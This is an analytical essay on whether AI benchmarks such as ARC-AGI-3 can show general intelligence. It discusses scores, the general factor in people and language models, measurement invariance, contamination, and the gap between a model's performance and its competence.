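When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. An increase from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months surely qualifies. In OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra a "meaningful step change".

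ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra wrote itself notes in a compressed notation it made up for each game, recording where things were, what each control did and which moves to make next. One plan was to extend one coloured mechanism to length 3, retract another to length 2 and shorten the first again. Earlier models had also taken notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise. The notes suggest that Astra was working out rules and planning with them, as the designers intended, rather than trying keys at random.

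### Fewer actions than the median player

ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people, even once they could finish the games. In OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now thinks a leading model either fails to understand a game or plays it about as efficiently as a person. SARBLOH's results fit this view. In one run, it failed to clear 40 of the 183 public levels, but it used 77% as many actions as the human baseline on a typical level that it cleared.

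Astra's result is more impressive because ARC Prize excludes people who got stuck on a level from that level's median. Astra was therefore more efficient than a typical successful player.

The testers had less reason to save actions, however. ARC Prize paid them for finishing games, not for finishing in few moves, and asked them to stop after about 20 minutes. Pressing a key to see what happened was often quicker than thinking about it. Astra could do a great deal of computing between moves without lowering its score, although the computing cost money. The run with the 96% result cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per attempt. In his paper, Chollet mentions that efficiency could also be measured in computing or energy, and people would still use far less energy.

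It is also hard to say how much Astra's priors helped. In replays, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 kept comparing the new games to Tetris, Sokoban, Pong and other old ones. This mostly misled them, but a better model might use the same knowledge well. Human players know video games too. Chollet's formula would give Astra less credit if its training had already supplied much of the solution, but we can't tell from the number of actions whether it had.

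Despite these reservations, the result is good evidence of generality in the learning sense, within a narrow setting. Astra learned the rules and goals of dozens of unfamiliar games with little trial and error. A system that could only repeat what it had memorised would not have managed this unless its developers had trained it on very similar games.

ARC Prize says the result is not proof of AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It points out that the games are *deterministic*, meaning the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and *closed-ended*, meaning the designers have fixed the goal. When someone learns to run a shop, by contrast, a price cut may raise sales one week and not the next, and they have to decide whether to aim for higher profits, shorter hours or a better reputation. The games also take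 minutes to learn rather than the years needed to learn a trade.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." A few months later, a nearly perfect score was not enough to show AGI. These positions are consistent, because passing a test can be necessary for AGI without being sufficient, and ARC Prize had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The claim that failing the test shows a lack of AGI is weaker. If failing to finish these games shows that a system lacks general intelligence, it should show the same about a person, and most human attempts at the public games ended before the game was finished.

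The foundation could make a stronger claim if it knew how well success at these games predicts success elsewhere. In 2019 Chollet listed the same uncertainty among the weaknesses of his first set of puzzles. He hoped that a system that solved them at a human level could learn a wide range of useful tasks from a few demonstrations, but he called this highly speculative. *ARC-AGI-3* gives some reason for doubt. It reports that the models of early 2026, despite their progress on the first two versions, could reason well only in fields where they already had extensive knowledge.

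### Choosing tasks that people find easy

ARC Prize designs its tests to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Choosing tasks this way has a large effect on the scores. Suppose that, out of 1,000 tasks, people and a machine can both do 700, only people can do 200, only the machine can do 60, and neither can do 40. On a random sample of all the tasks, people would score about 90% and the machine about 76%. If the designers used only the 200 tasks that only people can do, people would score 100% and the machine 0%. If they used only the 60 that only the machine can do, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers in a second, the scores would be reversed.

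Humanity's Last Exam was made harder for AI by discarding questions that models could answer. ARC Prize relied more on design, requiring each game to be unlike the others and unlike existing video games. It checked that random play almost never completed any level after the first, then tested the games on people to make sure that some could finish them. Both sets of designers looked for tasks at which machines do badly, so the 0.5% score in March did not mean that AI had 0.5% of a person's ability to learn, and the 62.7% score does not mean that AI has covered 62.7% of the distance to AGI.

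ARC Prize would reply that it wants to measure what it calls the "residual gap" between AI and human-level AGI, not AI's average ability, so it has to choose tasks that people still do better than machines. This approach is useful to researchers because a task that is easy for people and hard for machines is a sign that the machines lack something, and the replays help researchers see what it is.

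If capable designers kept looking for simple things that people can learn and machines cannot, and kept failing to find any, that would be better evidence of AGI than a high score on any one test. The gaps between people and machines seem to be closing faster than they used to. ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult from 2019 to 2024, whereas Astra came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 within six months, though only in its own company's harness. Increased effort may explain some of the difference, since the first ARC competition offered $20,000 in prizes and the 2026 competitions offer $2 million.

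But designers can find only the gaps between human and machine ability that their test format can show. ARC Prize needs tasks that fit on a small grid, take about 20 minutes and require no language or culture. Such tasks would never reveal that a machine could not tie a knot, remember a promise until the following month or tell that a colleague was upset.

The foundation is now considering how to test *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems improve AI systems, and open-ended innovation. Most people could not do either in a 20-minute session, so a test of either would probably have to drop the rule that tasks are easy for humans.

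## Whether success on some tests implies ability on the rest

Every AGI test leaves out most of what people can do. Psychologists' tests of people leave out nearly as much, yet a person's score on an hour of vocabulary questions, number series and shape puzzles predicts a good deal about how they will do at school, at work and on mental tests they have never taken. If machines' abilities were correlated in the same way, a narrow test could still be good evidence of broad ability. The ARC-AGI games' inability to test whether a machine remembers a promise, for example, would then matter much less.

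### The general factor in people

The general factor in Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory goes back to 1904, when the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests are positively correlated. He proposed that a single quantity, now called *g*, contributes to all of them. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many populations and with many sets of tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews this work and reports that the general factor usually accounts for 40–60% of the *variance*, a measure of how much people's scores differ. General factors from separately designed sets of tests correlate with each other at more than 0.95, so the choice of set hardly affects the factor a psychologist finds.

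Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations could appear without any such energy. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small, independent elements and each test draws on a random 300 of them. Any two tests will share about 90 elements, which is 30% of what each one uses, so people's scores on them will correlate at about 0.3. Every pair of tests will be positively correlated and factor analysis will find a general factor, although hardly any element affects all the tests. Other psychologists think abilities help each other grow, as when reading builds a child's vocabulary and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier.

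A school that only wants to predict marks can ignore the dispute between Spearman and Thomson, because the correlations are the same whoever is right. For machines, we don't yet know how test results correlate with untested abilities, so the cause of the correlations matters. If a machine had something like Spearman's *g*, more of it would improve everything the machine does, tested or not. If Thomson's account fits better, success on one task is evidence about another only if both draw on the same elements, and nobody has a list of the elements in a language model.

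### How ten tests can represent a domain

Psychologists have a formula for how well a set of tests represents the larger domain it comes from. If there are *k* tests and their average correlation with each other is *r*, the reliability of the total score is:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This is the correlation one should expect between the total on these tests and the total on another *k* tests from the same domain. With ten tests, average correlations of 0.3 and 0.05 give:

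10 × 0.3 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 0.81

10 × 0.05 / (1 + 9 × 0.05) = 0.34

A correlation of 0.3 between two tests is weak, but the total score on ten tests that correlate this much with one another represents the domain well. If the correlations were 0.05, a person who did well on one set of ten tests could easily do badly on another.

The formula is valid only if the tests are a fair sample of the domain, and its result does not show whether they are. Suppose a domain contains written and practical tests. The average correlation is 0.3 between tests of the same kind but only 0.05 between a written test and a practical one. An examiner who uses ten written tests will calculate a reliability of 0.81, because the formula uses only the correlations among those ten. Yet the total score on the written tests will have a correlation of just 0.14 with the total score on ten practical tests. AGI tests have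 a similar problem, since their designers prefer tasks that are easy to describe in writing and to mark.

### One large factor among language models

Researchers have applied the same methods to AI by treating language models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) calls the analogy with people mathematical rather than cognitive. This caution is sensible because the calculation needs only a table of scores and works the same way whatever produced them.

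Ryan Burnell, who later led the work on Google DeepMind's list of ten faculties, made an early attempt with Hao and other colleagues in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). They found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks and settled on three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. They had few models, mostly from the time of GPT-3, and describe the fit as "somewhat poor". A year later Ilić and Gignac, whose results Krakauer reports, analysed far more models and found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found one dominant factor. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but only 19 of the models had scores on all five benchmarks in his main analysis.

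| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | 82% (three factors together) |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | about 66% (one factor) |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% (one factor) |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% (one factor) |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the main factor's share tends to be larger when there are fewer tests. Its share would be 20% even with five completely unrelated tests, but about 4% with 27. Still, one factor also dominates in other recent analyses. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a share of almost 70% for the main factor, and finds up to two smaller factors that exceed what random data would produce. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research institute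 Epoch AI reports a share of about half. It used a larger and more varied collection of benchmarks and filled in many missing scores from similar models.

These results seem to support narrow tests more strongly for machines than for people. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 even when the benchmarks are in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. The combined score on ten tests with an average correlation of 0.73 would have a reliability of 0.96. If benchmarks were a fair sample of human abilities, a few would be enough to indicate ability on the rest.

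But the correlations describe only the benchmarks that people have built. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its 75% figure partly as a sign of poor testing, because many popular benchmarks may measure the same thing. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement over whether models have one factor or three to a lack of variety in the tests. Psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that covered most of human intelligence, and AI may require a different mix.

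### Why models' scores rise together

Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, and this alone would produce a general factor. Similarly, shoe size would correlate with vocabulary in a group of children aged 5 to 15, because both increase with age. In Krakauer's data, release date explains between 47% and 72% of the variance in scores on each benchmark. If release date explained 60% of the variance on each of two benchmarks that had nothing else in common, their scores would still correlate at 0.6.

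Krakauer therefore compared each model's scores with those expected for its release date. The general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, but all the correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, so the passage of time is only part of the explanation.

Another part is probably scale. Companies often release a large model and a small one on the same day, and the large one is usually better at everything. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues found that the logarithm of a model's size correlated at 0.70 with comprehension, 0.51 with reasoning and 0.49 with language modelling. However, models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling, so not every change to a model moves all its abilities in the same direction.

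Models also learn from much the same text. A model that learns more from the internet will know more law and more chemistry, so its scores on the two will rise together even if the subjects have no mental process in common. In that case, a good chemistry score would be a reason to expect success in other subjects that people write about, but not to expect the model to recognise a drum rhythm or keep a promise for a month.

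Finally, developers know which benchmarks their customers and competitors watch, and they work on all of them. Epoch AI contrasts two possible worlds, one "deep" and one "contingent". In the deep world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent world, the abilities are separate, and developers spend money to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but an ability that nobody had tested or trained would improve only in the deep one.

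Epoch AI finds a little evidence for the contingent world in a second, much weaker component of the scores. Models that rank high on it are good at agentic tasks, such as using a computer, and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and the improvement in agentic tasks did not carry over fully to mathematics. Epoch AI says this component is only borderline significant, and its list of models stops around GPT-5, so later models may differ.

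Krakauer also argues that models specialise in ways the general factor does not capture. When he removed the factor from the scores on his five benchmarks, 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this to mean that models gain one ability at the expense of another. Most of the effect, though, comes from the calculation. The five benchmarks depend on the factor almost equally, so once it is removed, each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero. If some are above zero, others must be below it, and the average correlation will be close to −1/4 whatever the models are like. But the calculation does not determine which pairs stay positive, so the positive correlations between competition mathematics and graduate-level science (0.59) and between school arithmetic and programming (0.53) are some evidence of two groups of abilities.

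Krakauer's title refers to a decline in the share of variance explained by the general factor, from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. The 64% figure is based on four models and four benchmarks, which he accepts are too few for a statistical test.

Epoch AI suggests a better way to tell the two worlds apart, which is to find a benchmark that measures something unusual, make sure that no model has trained on it, and see whether the scores follow the general factor. Outsiders can't easily do this because they don't know what is in the training data. It is also easy to choose the wrong benchmark, since those on which the best models fail get more attention than those on which they do as well as expected.

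Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) found in *On the Measure of a Model* that models with higher scores on the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks were often no better on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer, or on practical tasks such as picking out names in a text. This is some evidence against a single ability, but votes also depend on an answer's style and length, so a weak correlation with LMArena may reflect voters' preferences more than the models' abilities.

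Dhar and colleagues conclude that evaluators should stop looking for an underlying intelligence and instead measure average performance over a wide range of tasks. They imagine engineers building a robot to play handball, badminton and polo, who can aim for good average play at all three without believing in "athletic intelligence". They are right, but giving up on a common cause makes the choice of tasks more important. If nothing connects handball with polo, evaluators have to test the robot at polo to find out whether it can play.

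### Strong correlations and jagged profiles

A large general factor is compatible with the jagged profiles of AI systems, such as GPT-5's full marks for mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage. Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 on a mathematics test, and 1, 2 and 3 on a test of remembering promises on which most people score 90. The correlation between the tests is a perfect 1, so anyone who knows the mathematics scores can tell which model remembers best, but would be badly wrong to infer that it remembers as well as a person.

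Claims about AGI compare models with people, but correlations across models only reflect how models differ from each other. If every model scored zero for memory, factor analysis would not reveal the weakness because the scores would not vary. For the same reason, it does not reveal abilities that all adults share.

Few people have profiles as extreme as GPT-5's. If mathematics and memory have a correlation of 0.3, people who do better than 99% of others at mathematics will typically do better than about three-quarters at memory. An employer who hires a brilliant mathematician without testing her memory is therefore taking a small risk. But it would have been completely wrong to infer that GPT-5 had a good memory because it was good at mathematics.

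A machine's ability can also be uneven within a single subject. Suppose ten tasks run from very easy to very hard. One system passes the five easiest, and another passes the first, third, fifth, seventh and ninth. Both score 50%, but only the first system's failures can be predicted from difficulty. Dhar and colleagues propose measuring how concentrated a system's successes are among the easier tasks, and they count greater concentration as greater generality. Human exams routinely rely on this kind of order, because someone who can solve quadratic equations can nearly always add fractions.

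The evidence of jaggedness is strong enough that we can't infer all-round human ability from a few high scores. Extrapolation still has some use, since a new model that beats its predecessor on ten benchmarks will probably beat it on an eleventh of the same general kind. Burnell and colleagues, in their framework for Google DeepMind, advise against extrapolating too far even from a complete profile of mental abilities. They say that anyone who plans to use a system for a particular job should also test it on that job.

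### A program with an average IQ

*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) showed that a program can do well on a test without having the other abilities that a good score predicts in people. Pritika Sanghi, a student at Monash University in Australia, and David Dowe wrote the program in about 960 lines of the programming language Perl. It searched each question for keywords such as "number" and "sequence" to work out its type, then applied a rule for that type. For a number series, it checked whether the numbers went up by equal steps, multiplied by a constant or followed another common pattern. For a question about missing parts of words, it tried every possibility in a word list.

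It averaged 96 on 12 IQ tests, where the human average is about 100. On one test it scored 112.5.

The program had a lot of help. Sanghi and Dowe retyped most of the questions in a format it could read, and for multiple-choice questions it could not take in at all, they gave it the average score for guessing. It could not yet handle pictures, directions, comparisons, codes or grids of numbers. The psychologist Hans Eysenck wrote eight of the 12 tests. The program averaged about 106 on those and 78 on the other four, so if each source of tests counted once, its average would fall to about 83.

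Even so, a person who scored 107.5 or more on six of these tests, as the program did, could hold a conversation, find the way home and learn a card game. The program could only answer a few types of IQ question, and a small change in the wording could make it fail. Sanghi and Dowe suggested that either the program had some intelligence or IQ tests are comparatively easy to automate, because the examiner only reads out a list of questions and never follows up on an answer.

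In 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged computer scientists to produce a machine that could earn a real IQ score, though he doubted that anyone would try soon. Dowe and Hernandez Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that Sanghi and Dowe's 2003 program had already done quite well. But Detterman had asked for a new set of tests written specially for the machine, and Sanghi and Dowe had said that their program would fail a non-standard test.

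Unlike this program, modern language models can hold a conversation and do many other things. The example is still useful because it shows that what a test predicts depends on who or what takes it. Psychologists learned by studying people that IQ tests predict people's other abilities, but they could not have predicted from that evidence, however much they had, what a Perl script would do. A test may not even measure the same ability in people and machines.

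### The exchange in Nature

In February 2026 the journal Nature published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, who argue that AI already has human-level intelligence. Johnson summarises the argument in an article for the university, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on a website for philosophers, quotes the main passages. The argument runs roughly as follows:

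1. People have general intelligence, which means being able to do almost all the mental tasks a person can do. It requires breadth across fields such as language, mathematics and practical reasoning, and more than superficial ability in each.
2. It does not require perfection or mastery of everything, because no individual has either. Nor does it require a human-like mind or superhuman ability.
3. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. No single test settles the matter, but evidence accumulates, and the same standard should apply to machines.
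4. Leading language models converse well enough to pass a Turing test. They also win gold medals at olympiads and solve doctoral-level problems in several fields, which is more than we ask of most people.
5. Therefore these models have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues also argue that general intelligence does not require a body, because Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. They say it does not require learning from few examples either, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. Chollet holds almost the opposite view, that the faster learner is more intelligent.

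Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in Nature, and Marcus published a longer version in his newsletter. Their argument is:

1. General intelligence has historically meant robust, flexible ability across many environments, including unfamiliar ones.
2. Benchmarks test narrow skills under controlled conditions, and developers can train models for them. High scores are therefore poor evidence of how a model will cope when conditions change.
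3. Different processes can produce the same behaviour. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs that contain people, even photographs they have never seen, without being able to reason about people.
4. Outside the tests, AI's abilities are still unreliable and its economic effects modest.
5. Therefore success on benchmarks, even on many of them, is not enough to show general intelligence.

The fourth premise is the most outdated because it relies on studies of jobs from 2023 and on a forecast that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, all of which predate the models of 2026. The other premises do not depend on how good the latest model is.

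The two sides disagree most directly about whether we may judge machines as we judge people. Chen and colleagues are right that nobody demands a brain scan before calling someone intelligent. But an olympiad medal or exam result is evidence of many other abilities in a person, and not necessarily in a machine. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher who commented on the Daily Nous article, makes a related point about apples. A glance is normally enough to tell that an apple in a shop grew on a tree, but it wouldn't be if we knew that many people had been working hard to make convincing fakes. Maudlin considers it ordinary good reasoning, not prejudice, to take into account how a machine was made.

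Chen and colleagues can answer that models have shown ability directly in many fields, not just won one medal, and that each success leaves less to infer. This is their best argument, but the successes they list are mostly in language, mathematics and science. Their definition covers almost all the mental tasks a person can do, so they also need evidence about memory over weeks, learning on the job and the other abilities that benchmarks seldom test. Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed a similar problem with their treatment of the body. They define general intelligence by what people can do, but call it biased to require the abilities that depend on having a body.

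In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) raises a different objection. Vannacci argues that the way language models generate text already explains their behaviour, so there is no need to suppose that they are intelligent. On this view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that this mechanism could not explain. That standard seems too strict, because people would also fail it if neuroscientists ever explained all human behaviour by the workings of neurons.

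Marcus and his co-authors have more specific evidence that similar answers can come from different processes. In one study, people and language models judged how reliable news sources were, and their verdicts often agreed. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, however, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident verdicts. This difference is a good reason to doubt that the models had the same ability as the people. It is also a difference in behaviour, which the researchers found by examining the uncertain cases as well as the overall agreement.

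## Whether a score means the same for a machine as for a person

If a psychologist translates an English vocabulary test into Finnish, some of the hard words may have easy Finnish equivalents. A Finn and an English speaker with equally good vocabularies would then get different scores. Psychologists therefore check a translated test before using it to compare the two groups. AI researchers often skip this check when they give one test to people and language models, although people differ far more from language models than Finns do from English speakers.

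### Measurement invariance

The check uses the same simple model as factor analysis, with one term added:

score = intercept + loading × ability + noise

The added term, the *intercept*, is the score that someone with an ability of zero would get, perhaps by guessing. The loading is how many points each unit of ability adds, and the noise is whatever remains. A test has measurement invariance if all three work the same way in both groups. Two test-takers with the same ability then have the same chance of any given score, whichever group they belong to.

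Suppose a memory test presents longer and longer lists of digits, and the score is the length of the longest list repeated correctly. Suppose also that memory ability is rated from 0 to 10. In people, the intercept (the expected score when memory is 0) is 3, and the loading (the increase in score for each point of memory) is 0.5, so someone with a memory of 8 typically repeats seven digits. A language model still has the digits in its context when it answers, so it only needs to copy them. It might score 50 regardless of its memory, which means an intercept of 50 and a loading of zero. An examiner who applied the human formula would calculate the model's memory as (50 − 3) / 0.5 = 94, which is far above the maximum rating of 10.

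The model did repeat 50 digits, but the examiner is wrong to infer something about its memory from that, because the test strains memory in people and not in the model.

Invariance can also hold in part. If the loadings are equal but the intercepts differ, a five-point gap between two models reflects the same difference in ability as a five-point gap between two people. But nobody can tell from the scores whether a model has more of the ability than a person.

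### The case for dropping human tests

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) compares giving human tests to AI to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. A reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead. The makers of a psychological test choose its questions and work out what the scores mean by trying it on a sample of people. The scores may mean nothing for a different kind of test-taker until somebody repeats that work with test-takers of that kind.

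Their example is a personality-test question that asks whether the test-taker is inventive and finds clever ways to do things. It is supposed to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the question's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait explained about 36% (0.60²) of the variance in their answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained about 6%.

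The example is weaker than it looks because all 100 runs came from one model. If one person took the test 100 times, her answers would vary mainly with her mood and attention, so a low loading would not be surprising. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating a model as a population is debatable. Researchers could instead treat each model as an individual, but they would then need a representative sample of models, and nobody has settled what that would be.

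Similar average scores are not good evidence that models and people share a trait. Human averages on this kind of personality test lie near the middle of a five-point scale, and the test reverses the scoring of some questions to catch people who agree with everything. A model that gives the same answer to every question can therefore score close to the human average.

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, compared 17 models' scores on psychologists' questionnaires about sexism, racism and moral values with the models' behaviour in practical tasks. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to black and white people who were moving house, and advised on moral dilemmas. The questionnaire scores did not predict what the models did. For sexism and racism, models with worse scores even tended to behave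 better. Yet the questionnaires correlated with each other much as they do in people, so such correlations are not enough to show that a score means the same for a model as for a person.

This is strong evidence against using these questionnaires on models, but it may not apply to tests of ability. A model can learn to give tolerant answers about women without changing how it writes letters, but it cannot fake a correct proof.

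Sühr and colleagues also doubt that benchmark scores are comparable between models. The multiple-choice exam MMLU has 1,763 questions in law and 303 in chemistry. A developer can raise a model's overall score by training it on law, but that would not make the model more generally intelligent. They would keep benchmarks for ranking models and develop new tests for whatever traits distinguish AI systems from each other. They do not say what those traits are, so it is hard to judge how well the new tests would work.

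In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that researchers have to start from human abilities but need not limit themselves to them. They are answering the view that human cognition is the only suitable standard because it is the only undisputed example of thinking with language. Following the philosopher Ali Boyle, they treat an ability such as human memory as a guide to what to look for in a machine. Researchers may then revise the list of abilities based on what they find.

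This seems better than dropping human tests altogether, particularly for AGI, since most definitions compare it with people. Invariance also matters only when someone infers a further ability from a score, not when they just need the tested work done.

### What benchmark designers check

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 language model benchmarks. The team searched the proceedings of leading conferences up to 2024, and 29 specialists then assessed the papers using a common list of questions.

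About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 48% of those definitions contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Of the papers, 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, 32% compared the results with a human baseline, and 16% used statistical tests or gave margins of error. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

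These figures are approximate because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference, and it predates GDPval and ARC-AGI-3.

Exams written for people can carry assumptions about them, and one of Bean and colleagues' examples is AIME, an American mathematics competition. AIME forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. This is sensible for students because it lets the exam focus on mathematical ideas. But language models can have trouble with large numbers, and a high AIME score would not reveal that.

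Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks whose results were unreliable or too close together, and compared how the rest ranked the models. Benchmarks of different abilities often agreed as well as benchmarks of the same ability, although two reasoning benchmarks, for example, should agree better with each other than with a knowledge benchmark. A large general factor in the models' scores would explain this, and Desai and colleagues did not remove that factor before comparing the rankings.

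Question format also mattered. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (whether a model turns down harmful requests), a shared format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. For example, a multiple-choice benchmark of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like refusal benchmarks with written answers.

BBQ, a benchmark that companies often use to report social bias, has a particularly clear problem. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to identify who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a prejudice about men, or because it reasons badly and picks a name. Models' rankings on BBQ's accuracy score resembled their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than those on other bias benchmarks.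 A company could therefore improve its reported result on bias by making its model better at reasoning.

### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish *performance*, how well someone does on a task, from *competence*, the underlying capacity to do it well in good conditions. A student who copies from her neighbour performs well without being competent, while one who knows the subject but panics performs badly despite being competent. Millière and Rathkopf complain that AI researchers mostly consider the first kind of case. They readily doubt a model's successes but take its failures at face value, which is a bias unless they have reason to think failures are more reliable evidence.

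### Right answers without the intended ability

Contamination is the most familiar way for a model to succeed like the copying student. GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, has been public for years. When researchers wrote new problems of the same kind, models scored significantly lower on them. Bean and colleagues take this as a likely sign that the models had seen the original problems. They add that a benchmark can become contaminated without anyone copying an answer, because developers who keep whichever training methods raise the score gradually specialize their models for that benchmark.

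ConceptARC, a set of simple grid puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI-1, provides another example. Each puzzle is built around an idea such as "inside and outside", and the set has been public since 2023. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles on the same 16 ideas, and checked 1,600 of them by hand. Eight models that anyone can download averaged 54% on the old puzzles and 31% on the new ones. Mondorf and colleagues say that contamination could have inflated the scores on the old puzzles, but they have not shown that it did. The new puzzles may also be harder. In counting puzzles, for instance, the new versions show the answer as coloured stripes laid over the grid, while the originals usually used separate bars.

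Each new puzzle also has ten test grids instead of three, which makes it harder to succeed by luck. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. These two figures would be about the same if it had either fully understood each rule or missed it completely. It solved 63% of all grids, so if its successes had been scattered at random, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the puzzles. The model therefore seems to have found something useful in most puzzles, but often a partial rule that worked on only some grids. It may also have understood some rules but made mistakes applying them, as people do.

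In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute gave ConceptARC's 480 original test items to three models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models received each grid as rows of numbers, with one number for each colour, and had to produce the output grid and describe the rule behind it. The researchers then judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong.

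In one puzzle the solver has to return the colour in the middle of a row. Each colour is represented by a number, and Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appeared least often, sort them and take the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and gave the right answer, although the numbers are only labels and the designers could have assigned them differently.

With written grids and the ability to run code, o3 solved 76% of the items, slightly more than the 73% people solved in an earlier study. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, as did about 27% of Gemini's and about 19% of Claude's, compared with about 7% of people's.

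The comparison with people is less certain than these percentages suggest, because around 19% of people's correct answers came with no rule, or with one too unclear to classify. If all of those answers had relied on unintended or wrong rules, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That assumption is extreme, and the real difference is probably large, but we can't tell from the study how large.

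People also saw coloured pictures, so they could not sort colours by number. Beger and colleagues accept that people might use similar shortcuts if they had to work from numbers, which nobody has tested. Their main point still holds. Others had cited high scores on written grids as evidence that models reason with human-like abstractions, but for about a quarter of o3's correct answers, the rule it gave did not describe such an abstraction.

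When the models received pictures instead, o3's score underestimated how well it could find the rules. The score fell to 29%, but o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the items. It often understood the puzzle but failed to produce the correct grid, partly because the models had trouble seeing how many rows and columns there were.

### Wrong answers despite the ability

Millière and Rathkopf use the term *auxiliary factor* for anything outside the ability under test that makes a system fail. They describe three kinds in language models.

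*Auxiliary task demands* are requirements that the tester did not mean to measure. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, for example, studied whether models can tell that "every child has studied" is grammatical and "every child have studied" is not. A tester can ask a model which sentence is better, or compare the probabilities the model assigns to them. Models often did better on the second method, because a model can follow a rule of grammar without being good at answering questions about it.

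*Computational bottlenecks* limit how much work a model can do before it answers. A student may fail to multiply two large numbers in her head but succeed with pen and paper. Language models likewise solve many more problems if they can write out intermediate steps. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of an experimental model that works through a problem in repeated internal steps, without writing them out. It had to complete a sentence by naming what was too big when someone tried to put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars. After a few steps it favoured "jars", and after more steps it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Only the number of steps had changed, so the first answer was poor evidence that the model could not solve the problem.

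*Mechanistic interference* happens when a model has learned a good method but something else it has learned interferes with it. Researchers have studied this in small networks trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2. A network first memorises the answers to its training examples and later develops a general method. For a while it has both, and the memorised answers still cause mistakes on new sums. A tester could not tell from the low score that the network had already learned the general method.

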